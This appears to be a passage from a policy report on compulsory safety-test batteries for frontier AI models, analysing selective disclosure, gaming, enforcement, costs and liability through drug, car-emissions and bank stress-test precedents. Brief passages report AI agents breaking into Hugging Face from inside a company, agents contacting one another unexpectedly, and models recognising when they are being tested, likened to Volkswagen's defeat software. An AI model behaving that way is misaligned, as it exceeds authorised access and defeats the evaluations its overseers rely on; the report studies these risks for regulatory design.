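Developers will keep running their own tests after a battery is in force. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and reports the result, but can then run others in secret and reveal only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many more experiments the sender can run. In their model the sender picks the public experiment, whereas a regulator picks the battery, but in both cases outsiders have reason to suspect that unfavorable results from other tests are being withheld.

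In their example, the receiver has three possible responses, which could stand for a regulator's options. The regulator refuses release if it thinks the probability that a model is safe is below 1/3, allows a limited release between 1/3 and 2/3, and allows a full release above 2/3. Suppose the battery leaves that probability at exactly 1/2, and the developer then runs a private test that shows whether the model is safe. If the model is safe, the developer publishes the result and gets a full release. If it isn't, the developer says nothing and hopes to keep the limited release.

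A regulator that understands this has to think again about developers that report only the battery. Let c be the probability that a developer was able to run the extra test. The developers that stay silent are those that couldn't run it, half of whose models are safe, and those that ran it and got bad news. The belief in "safe" for a silent developer is therefore:

(1 − c) / (2 − c)

If c is 0.5, the belief falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the lowest that still allows a limited release. If c is 0.6, it falls to 0.29 and the regulator refuses release. A developer that ran the required tests, reported them honestly and had no means of doing more would then be refused because other developers might be hiding tests.

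Dai and colleagues find that this suspicion disappears if the receiver knows exactly how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the number is three, the sender can run all three, even uninformative ones, and show every result to prove that it is hiding nothing. Nobody knows this number for a frontier developer, which can test a model thousands of times. A log of the developer's test runs could serve the same purpose if an outsider could confirm that it was complete.

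The problem also disappears when the developer has nothing to gain from adding evidence to the public result. With the same cut-offs, a model that passes four or five of the required tests already qualifies for full release. A model that passes three is at 0.36, so its developer has a strong incentive to keep testing in private until it gets a result worth showing. A regulator should therefore be most suspicious of extra evidence that follows a middling result, and most insistent on seeing the rest of the developer's private results.

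Most of the paper's results concern what the sender loses, but the receiver can benefit from being suspicious. If there is no upper limit on how many experiments the sender might have run, one possible outcome is that the receiver assumes the worst about anything short of proof, so the sender chooses a public experiment that reveals the whole truth. No developer or regulator has an experiment that could do this for the safety of a frontier model.

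### What a fixed list misses

A regulator can only require tests it has thought of. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test the brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not with a heavier rider, and they don't have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

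OpenAI's staff noticed unwanted contact between agents that the company's own published tests missed. An outside regulator drawing up a list of tests would probably have left it out too.

A fixed battery also becomes outdated. A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities by scoring above a threshold, and as models improve, nearly all of them may do so, including those with good safeguards. If 90% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones failed, a failure would lower the probability that a model is safe only from 0.50 to 0.49. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends requiring companies that use a benchmark to show compliance to disclose when its designers last updated it and whether anyone has checked for test questions in the training data. It calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" but a precondition for stronger ones. With a fixed battery, the regulator is responsible for how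 old the tests are and would have to make these disclosures about its own tests.

The battery may also crowd out other tests. The engineers who would run it are often the same people who would otherwise investigate odd behavior they recently noticed. A company that has done all the legally required tests may find it harder to justify another month of testing that nobody has required. Developers might also train their models to do well on the listed tests, which would make the results less informative.

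The usual reply is to treat the battery as a minimum, so that every developer runs the required tests and must also report any other serious danger it finds. This would cover the case of the agents contacting one another, because OpenAI's staff already knew about it. But the duty to report other dangers can discourage developers from running tests outside the battery, because they don't have to run those tests but must publish any serious danger they find.

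Suppose a regulator allows release when it is at least 90% confident that a model is safe. A model has passed four of five required tests, and the regulator's confidence is 92%, so the developer can release it. The developer's staff then suggest a sixth test of their own. A pass would raise the regulator's confidence to 97%, and the model could still be released. A failure, which is about 15% likely, would lower it to 62% and stop the release. If the developer cares only about getting permission, it won't run the sixth test.

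Developers also want to fix faults before customers find them, and they may have to pay for the harm their products do. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must compensate every victim wants to know its product's risk under either disclosure rule. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes because they could cost far more than any company owns.

The reporting duty also needs enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover what a firm knows, since it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. Even a clear duty may not make firms report on time. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US drug regulator. Only 41% of the trials met the one-year deadline.

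The design of the duty can reduce the damage. If the duty covers dangerous behaviour that staff notice anywhere, including in ordinary use, a developer can't escape it just by skipping formal tests. A regulator could also require more tests or safeguards when the first results don't show that a model is acceptably safe, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. If the regulator announces beforehand which results will lead to which extra tests, it can respond to a particular model without giving up its commitment.

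With these additions, a floor is better than a fixed list alone. The regulator gets the battery's results even if developers run fewer voluntary tests, so it can lose only some of the extra testing, and it learns about dangers that developers have already found. The case for the reporting duty would be much weaker without the battery, because developers could then avoid all bad news by not testing.

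### Will the regulator keep to its own rule?

The regulator will find its rule hardest to keep when a model has passed four tests and only the fifth is delaying its launch. The probability that the model is safe is then already 0.988, so waiving the last test looks harmless.

That figure is right only if chance decided which test was late. If the developer has tried all five tests in private and delays the one its model would fail, it can show four clean passes whenever its model would pass at least four of the five, and 3.2% of those models are unsafe. If the regulator is willing to waive two tests and the developer uses the same tactic, the regulator would estimate that 3.6% of the models with three clean passes were unsafe, when the true share would be 14%.

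A legal deadline can have the same effect without anyone asking for a favour. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that such a rule would bind developers least when the agency was most overloaded. The American AI Security Act would also allow a model's release if the government didn't finish in time.

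Without a deadline, an agency could block a model by doing nothing. But if an unfinished review counts as permission, a developer that fears the result has a reason to submit its model late, or at the same time as its rivals. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. Alternatively, the regulator could let the model go out on time but require the remaining tests to continue and their results to be published. The public would face the risk for longer, but the regulator would still get a full set of results, and developers would gain less from delay.

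The power to block a release gives the tests more force, but it also makes these problems worse. Khan describes an evaluator without that power as, in practice, a well-funded government team that attacks models and publishes what it finds. A regulator that wants to learn about models could get most of what it needs from such a team, and companies would have less reason to lobby the team because it couldn't block a launch. Khan objects that publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe if the developer ignores it. Anthropic's rival framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, but officials would then have to withstand pressure over every major release.

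A regulator also can't commit to tests that don't exist. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it measures. If the law requires tests in these areas before anyone has designed them, the regulator will have to settle the details case by case while a developer waits.

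Ordinary administrative law could help hold the regulator to the tests it has set. In the United States, an agency that wants to change a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, which makes it hard to drop a test quietly for one company. The same procedure makes it slow to replace a test that has stopped working. A regulator could limit that problem by reviewing the list of tests on preset dates and applying each revision only to models submitted afterwards. Developers with a model under review would then have nothing to gain from lobbying for a change.

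## What has mandatory testing done for drugs, cars and banks?

Drug companies, carmakers and large banks have faced compulsory tests for years, and their regulators made different choices about how much to fix in advance and how much to reveal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies design their own drug trials but makes them file the plan first. Car regulators published their emissions test in second-by-second detail. The Federal Reserve announced the hypothetical recession it used to test banks, but for years kept secret the models it used to estimate their losses.

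### Drugs: the same trials in two records

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, with a plan for how it will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, the company reports the results of the planned analysis and hands over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. This is close to a fixed battery of tests, except that the company writes them.

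The company can also publish the trials in medical journals, which for a long time had no such rule. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA and journal records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. They obtained the FDA's internal reviews, some through freedom of information requests, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

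| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the outcome named in the trial's plan. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable outcome.

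We can calculate the likelihood ratio from the numerical example with real data here. A trial that the FDA considered positive had a 97% chance of appearing in a journal as positive (37 of 38), and any other trial had a 31% chance (11 of 36). The ratio is about 3.2, so a positive article raised the probability that the trial had succeeded from 51% to 77%. The FDA didn't need to infer this from articles because it had the trial results.

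Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Their average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' scores in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated it by 32%. The drugs still worked, and the FDA had approved all 12. A regulator with complete results can therefore approve a product that failed half its trials and still have a sounder idea of what it does than someone who reads only the journals.

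Of the drug studies discussed here, this one best supports a causal interpretation. It compares each trial with itself, so differences between drugs, patients or decades can't explain the gap. Something that happened between the trial and its publication must have caused it. The study can't show whether companies withheld the articles or editors rejected them, or how much testing there would have been under a different law.

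### Did registration make reporting more honest?

From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) were published with honest conclusions, up from 11% for the older drugs (the follow-up classifies one of the older trials differently from the original). The amount by which journals overstated the drugs' advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

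The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Five of the six unpublished trials were of a single drug, vilazodone. Two more negative trials were published only in a combined article, where a different statistical method produced a positive result. For the two newest drugs, by contrast, the journal articles matched the FDA's conclusions on every trial. According to the follow-up, it is reasonable to credit the new rules with a major role, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

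The change was larger in trials of heart treatments. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

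All the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had. Before registration, researchers could measure a dozen outcomes and present the most successful as the main result. About a quarter of the earlier articles never identified a main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a benefit on at least one other outcome related to heart disease. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

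That check makes the explanation plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish it. Registration began for every trial at the same time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, and industry contributed to nearly all the later trials, which should have made favorable results more common. But they can't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments could add less benefit. They conclude that their design does not allow causal inferences.

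Frontier developers have similar freedom in how they score a test, for example in how they count refusals. Registering the scoring rule beforehand would remove that freedom, no matter who wrote the test.

### A duty that nobody enforced

The 2007 law also required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register within a year. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), mentioned earlier, found that compliance was poor and not improving. Only 41% of trials met the deadline, and by September 2019 only 64% of the trials that were due had posted any results.

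Commercial sponsors reported results on time more often than universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. This pattern looks more like organisations never assigning anyone to do the paperwork than companies hiding bad drugs, although commercial trials that missed the deadline were more likely than other late trials to stay unreported.

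The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fines. The agency told them that it preferred voluntary compliance.

In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report trial results. Its analysis found that about 30% of the trials probably covered by the law still had no results posted. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose the period it had examined, so the figure can't be compared directly with the one for 2019. The FDA's commissioner suggested that some sponsors were hiding unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), who advise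 companies on FDA law, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. They count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021.

The FDA gets far more cooperation from companies that still need its approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that the agency's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to keep a drug off the market, which weakens once it has approved the drug. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later had completed 26 of them.

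This casts doubt on the idea that a regulator can learn what it needs from frontier developers without the power to block a release. That approach might still work if fines were automatic, or if a developer with missing results couldn't submit its next model. If failing to report had no consequences, the best-organised developers would probably still submit their results, but the rest would leave gaps.

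### Cars that recognised the test

In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. Europe's old test lasted about 20 minutes. Regulators published the pattern, so every carmaker faced the same conditions and anyone with the equipment could repeat the test.

It also meant that a car could detect when it was being tested. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained how Volkswagen's diesel cars did this. Their software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides reached up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratory results were genuine, so an auditor who checked Volkswagen's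 reports against its test records would have found no discrepancy.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. Here too, regulators got the information by using their power to withhold approval. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after they made clear that they would not certify its diesel cars for the next model year.

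Carmakers also gamed the test for carbon dioxide, mostly by legal means such as specially preparing the test car. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia study, compared official European figures with drivers' real fuel use. It found that cars emitted about 9% more than their official value in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell 29%, from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. After adjusting for the gap in each year, the average fell only 8%, from roughly 185 to 170 grams.

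Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used Dutch drivers' fuel purchases to study the same problem. They found that gaming rose sharply after Europe began to regulate carbon emissions, but that car buyers probably gained from it overall. Buyers got less reliable information about fuel use, but gaming was cheaper than building cleaner cars, and carmakers passed on much of the saving in lower prices. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Customers of an AI company might likewise have little reason to complain about a gamed safety test if other people would suffer most of the harm.

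In September 2017, Europe began requiring new types of car to pass a test for nitrogen oxides and particles on real roads, with varying routes and traffic. The limit for nitrogen oxides was lenient at first, at 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later fell to 1.43 times. Roadside measurements since then show that diesel cars approved under this rule pollute much less than the generation before them. Technology improved over the same years, but carmakers had little reason to fit controls that worked outside the laboratory until a test could detect them.

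For carbon dioxide, Europe only replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one. The new test gave regulators better information for a while, but then carmakers began to adapt to it. The ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from about 8% for cars new in 2018 to 14% by 2022.

### Banks and the secret models

A stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run such tests on the largest banks since the financial crisis of 2008. Each year it publishes a scenario that includes figures for unemployment and house prices, runs the banks' data through its own models, and publishes the results. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses.

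For most of that time the Fed described its models only in general terms. It worried that banks that knew the equations would buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, and that they would copy the models instead of assessing risks themselves. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which every bank would miss the same risks.

In a hypothetical example, two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the Fed's model wrongly predicts 4% for one and 8% for the other. A bank that doesn't know this and holds equal amounts of both gets a correct prediction of 6%. A bank that has read the model can game it by holding only the first kind. The model then predicts a 4% loss, the bank sets aside enough to cover that, and in a recession it is short by a third of its losses.

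Secrecy also has a drawback, which Leitner and Williams weigh against its benefits in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). A bank that can't see the regulator's model may avoid a good loan in case the model rates it at 8%. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that revealing something about the model can still be worthwhile, for example when a shortage of capital wouldn't do much damage. That condition would be hard to meet for the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so their argument favours more secrecy there.

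The banks wanted the Fed to publish its models. In December 2024 the Fed said it would seek comment on them, and the next day several banking and business groups sued it. They argued that a test that sets a legal requirement is in effect a rule, which the public has a legal right to see and comment on before it applies. They also complained that banks' requirements jumped from year to year for reasons the banks couldn't check.

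In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models and take public comments on them and on future changes. It argued that outside scrutiny would expose errors and make the Fed more accountable. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, opposed the plan, warning that banks would game the published models and that a slow public process would make the test hard to update. In February 2026 the Fed finalized the scenario for that year's test but kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments.

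Both sides have a point, and there is little direct evidence from the past because the Fed had never let banks see the full models. An older case supports Barr's worry about updating. Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies behind much of the US mortgage market, used a stress test with a published model. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's settings while the rule was in force, and that the test's scenario for falling house prices was too mild. These flaws were enough to make the test fail even without gaming, and the government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

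An AI regulator could separate the parts of a test that the Fed's critics and defenders argue about. Developers need to know the subject, conditions, scoring and threshold so they can prepare and challenge an unfair decision, but they don't need to see the questions.

### What carries over to AI

Carpenter and Ezell describe the FDA's system as approval regulation, in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. They take no position on whether this system is ideal, even for medicines. They ask what made it workable there and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI.

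The first condition is that the regulator can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, and the millionth patient takes the same one as the patients in the trial. An AI model can change after approval, because its developer can retrain it and another company can connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Each change can alter the danger, and it is unclear how much a model must change before it counts as a new product and needs a new test. These changes also make evidence harder to pool. Doctors can add up reports of liver damage from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, while reports about a model may concern many different versions.

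Drug regulators also mostly know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has an agreed definition, established measurements and known consequences, so researchers can count cases in a trial and estimate how likely it is. For frontier models, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to the harms, or even list them all. The tests are also less direct. An antidepressant trial measures depression in people who have it, whereas a virology test measures whether a model can answer questions, and somebody still has to judge what that means for the chance of an attack.

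A test just before release comes too late for some AI risks, because a model can be dangerous during development. A drug that fails its trials is shelved and harms nobody, but a model that fails its tests could still be stolen, or do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Drug trials are also harder to hide than AI tests. A trial needs patients, doctors and hospitals, so a company can hardly run one without outsiders noticing. This is partly why the FDA's files could serve as a complete record for checking the journals. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers in an afternoon without outsiders knowing. Bank supervisors are much better placed than CAISI to notice when a company hides something. They see hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, while CAISI's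 entire budget is $15 million.

Some features of the AI industry make approval regulation easier. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and regulators could find those companies by tracking the hardware. Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of their objections proves approval regulation impossible for AI, and that better tests or a change in the industry could weaken the objections.

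Their objections also apply more strongly to approving a model than to requiring a report on it. To certify a model as safe, a regulator needs to know that its tests cover the serious harms. It doesn't need that assurance to require a report of how the model performs on five tests, as long as nobody treats the results as evidence about risks the tests don't cover.

The evidence on selective reporting probably applies best to AI, because it depends on what people do with unwelcome results rather than on the product. The Volkswagen case may even understate the problem for AI. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, whereas some models already show signs of recognising tests without anyone having programmed them to. The experience with approval is the hardest to apply, because tests for loss of control do not yet have the kind of history that drug testing had. The FDA's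 standards developed over decades alongside pharmacology and medical statistics, and cancer researchers had worked out much about how to run trials in phases before the agency adopted the idea.

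## What do mandatory tests cost, and whom do they deter?

Drug companies pay for their own trials. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of about $20 million to more than $300 million for late-stage trials, and uses $50 million in its own calculations. That $50 million is more than three times CAISI's annual budget. AI tests can be much cheaper because they don't require recruiting patients and waiting to see whether they recover. But their cost still affects how much they detect and which developers are willing to take them.

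### Who pays for what

Computing is the easiest cost to quantify. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems with a spending limit of $300 per problem for each model, or $20,400 for the whole set. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, also limits each problem to 72 hours of working time. A full run could therefore take up to 204 days if the model works on the problems one at a time, or about three days if it works on them all at once.

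Tests also need experts. Bloom, a mathematician, picked the 68 problems from 652 candidates. A computer program checks the proofs, so marking them takes little human effort. Biology tests are harder to automate, because specialists may have to write the questions, take the test to provide a human score and judge some of the answers. Most of this work is done once per test rather than once per model, so a regulator that gives every developer the same test can spread the cost until it has to replace the questions.

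Delay may cost a developer more than the tests themselves. Suppose a model would earn $200 million in profit over the year before a successor replaces it on a fixed date. A 30-day delay would cost about $16 million, and the 60 days that the American AI Security Act could require would cost about $33 million. The loss would be smaller if customers kept using the old model in the meantime or if testers could start before the product was finished, and larger if a rival that didn't have to wait took the customers.

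Developers also risk exposing secrets, such as how the model works and where its safeguards are weak. An attacker who obtains that information could harm the public as well as the developer.

Taxpayers pay for the government's testers. If each evaluation cost the government $2 million, an invented figure, CAISI's $15 million would cover about seven a year if it did no other work. Testing three models a year from each of six companies would cost $36 million. At that rate, the $100 million that Sexton wants for CAISI doesn't look extravagant, but a different cost per evaluation could change that conclusion.

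### What a small budget can miss

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) on the Erdős benchmark, with one attempt at each. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the problems had solutions by about the end of October. Neither figure shows what Astra could have done with more money, because the first reflects only one attempt for $300 and the second includes solutions found without AI.

Giving every model the same budget makes the comparison fair, which is the main purpose of such a benchmark. But a regulator wants to know what a determined attacker could do, and that attacker may have a larger budget. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after 24 hours would have recorded none.

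Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 20 attempts on average, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but someone who can pay for ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success.

In the numerical example, safe models pass the test with probability 0.9 and unsafe models with probability 0.3, so a single pass raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.50 to 0.75. If a smaller budget raised an unsafe model's chance of passing to 0.6, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 3 to 1.5, and a single pass would raise the probability that a model is safe from 0.50 to only 0.60.

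A tester can still save money by starting with a cheaper test. If a $300 test reveals a dangerous ability, the tester doesn't need to spend $30,000 looking for it. Models that look harmless in the first test need the larger budget.

### Why a developer might submit an unsafe model

A developer that must pass a test before selling a model may still expect to profit from submitting a model it knows is unsafe. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a drug company deciding whether to pay $10 million for a trial. An effective drug wins approval 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to receive only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects $50 million and runs the trial. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be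 useless.

In general, a developer that knows its product is bad gains by applying if:

chance of a false pass × profit from a pass > cost of the test

Bates and colleagues apply this condition to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company could expect to gain or lose by testing a placebo.

| What the company must show | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If approval is worth $10 billion |
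|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter standard | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the drug aducanumab after only one of two trials produced a statistically significant result.

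Now suppose that an AI developer pays $2 million for the whole battery and earns $200 million if its model passes. An unsafe model isn't worth submitting if its chance of passing is below 1%. With the pass rates from the numerical example, the outcome depends on how many of the required tests a model must pass:

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Expected gain if unsafe | Expected gain if safe |
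|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 30% | +$58 million | +$178 million |
| Pass at least four of five | 3.1% | +$4.2 million | +$182 million |
| Pass all five | 0.24% | −$1.5 million | +$116 million |

Only the strictest rule, which requires five passes, deters developers of unsafe models, and it also rejects 41% of safe models. The deterrence adds little. Among 1,000 models, half of them unsafe, requiring five passes instead of four would cut the number of unsafe models accepted from about 15 to 1 even if every developer still applied, so deterrence would prevent only about one more unsafe model from being accepted.

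Deterrence matters much more when the number of bad applicants has no obvious limit, as with drugs, where a company can always find another useless compound to try. Few companies can train a frontier model, so a regulator is less likely to face many developers who knowingly submit unsafe models. It can also deter them with less harm than by failing safe models, for example by requiring a deposit that developers forfeit if they fail. Under the four-of-five rule, a deposit of $4.3 million would be just enough to make applying with an unsafe model unprofitable. The developer of a safe model would lose about $350,000 on average.

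Free retakes weaken deterrence. A 1% chance of a false pass becomes 2.97% over three independent attempts, giving the developer of an unsafe model an expected return of $5.9 million on the $2 million it pays. If the developer must pay the full fee each time, a retake is worthwhile only if the first attempt was. Under the four-of-five rule, each attempt is worthwhile even at the full fee, and three attempts raise an unsafe model's chance of passing from 3.1% to 9%. A developer may have a good reason for a retake, such as having fixed the model. The regulator can allow for that and still count the earlier failure as evidence, unless the fix was large enough to make it a different model.

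Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows whether its product works. AI developers are often unsure how dangerous their models are, and a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will apply under any of these rules. The calculation is also irrelevant where developers must take the tests but can release the model whatever the results.

### Could a regulator write rules that only safe developers accept?

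A regulator could let the strength of the evidence determine how much a developer may earn, instead of choosing between approval and refusal. Bates and colleagues show that such a rule deters every applicant with a bad product if it lets such an applicant earn, on average, no more than the test costs. They also prove that these are the best rules for a regulator that has no idea how many applicants have bad products and wants to guard against the worst case.

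One such rule would cap a developer's earnings at the $2 million cost of the battery multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its results. Five passes have a ratio of 243, which puts the cap at $486 million, so the developer could keep the full $200 million the model can earn. The cap would be $23 million for four passes and $1.1 million for three. A developer with an unsafe model would then expect to earn about $1.3 million, less than it paid for the tests, while one with a safe model would expect $126 million. That is $8 million more than it would expect if the model had to pass all five tests to be sold.

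Regulators don't normally cap a company's earnings, but they could limit how many customers may use a model until they have better evidence. This limit would work less well against catastrophic risks, because a single customer may be able to cause the harm.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which legal requirements can be turned into rules that attract every compliant provider and deter all the others. They assume that the regulator sees only a model's outputs, since companies guard the rest as trade secrets. Their answer is that such rules exist only if mixing non-compliant models can never produce a compliant one. (In mathematical terms, the non-compliant distributions of evidence must form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set.)

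A checklist can easily violate this condition. Suppose a model passes only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 10% of biology questions and fewer than 10% of hacking questions. Model A has rates of 14% and 2%, and model B has 2% and 14%, so both fail. But if a provider sends each question to one of them at random, the combined service has a rate of 8% on both subjects and passes, although neither model has become safer.

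The regulator could close this loophole by banning every mixture of non-compliant models. In this example, it would have to require the two rates to add up to less than 10%. That rule would exclude an honest provider whose rate is 6% on each subject, well within both original limits.

Average scores are also a flawed measure of danger in this example, because an attacker who gets a refusal from one model can ask again until the question reaches the other. A regulator with access to the underlying models could test each separately, which would solve this problem but expose more of the developer's secrets.

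### What does liability add?

A test can stop a developer from releasing a bad model, but by then the developer has already decided how risky a model to build. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model this decision in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects on society are less predictable. The developer collects the algorithm's value from its customers and suffers only its own small share of the harm. It can try the algorithm on a few users first, and in this version of their model the trial reveals the harm exactly.

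Suppose the regulator requires the trial and then approves any algorithm that does more good than harm. The developer can build a cautious design worth $180 million to itself, which does $20 million of harm to others, or a daring one worth $220 million, which does $100 million of harm. Society gains $160 million from the first and $120 million from the second. The regulator would approve either, so the developer builds the daring one because it earns more.

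Guerreiro and colleagues concluded in a September 2024 revision that the ideal approval rule works only if the regulator can commit to it. Even if the regulator announces that it will approve only the cautious design, the developer can build the riskier one. Approving it would then be better for society than banning it, so the developer can expect the regulator to give in.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause removes the conflict, as long as they can pay. Because they may not be able to, Guerreiro and colleagues also consider liability capped at the developer's revenue. For example, an untested model might bring in $200 million and have a 10% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but under the cap the developer expects to pay only $20 million, so it releases the model. If a compulsory test first shows that the model will cause the harm, the developer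 drops it, because releasing it would mean losing all the revenue. In the 2023 version, capped liability and compulsory testing together lead to the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, without the developer needing anyone's approval.

That result depends on a perfect test. If a 2% chance of $20 billion in harm remains after a model passes the test, the expected harm is $400 million, but the developer expects to pay only $4 million. So it will release a model that does society more harm than good. In the 2024 revision, where tests leave some uncertainty, Guerreiro and colleagues find that capped liability makes developers too willing to release. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for the power to block a model's release when the risks are catastrophic, because no available test can rule those risks out.

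Liability also works less well when developers and regulators disagree about the risks, a problem Guerreiro and colleagues raised in the 2024 revision. An optimistic developer expects to pay little for future damage, so the threat of liability hardly affects it. The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes, which the developer would have a reason to lie about.

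In a May 2026 preprint, the latest version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the algorithm or have it withdrawn. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society, and the regulator doesn't need to commit in advance or know what the developer believes. But this version assumes the algorithm has already been designed, so it leaves out the developer's choice of design, which caused the problem in the 2023 version. The two-stage policy is therefore a way to handle risky models after companies have built them, rather than to discourage companies from building them.

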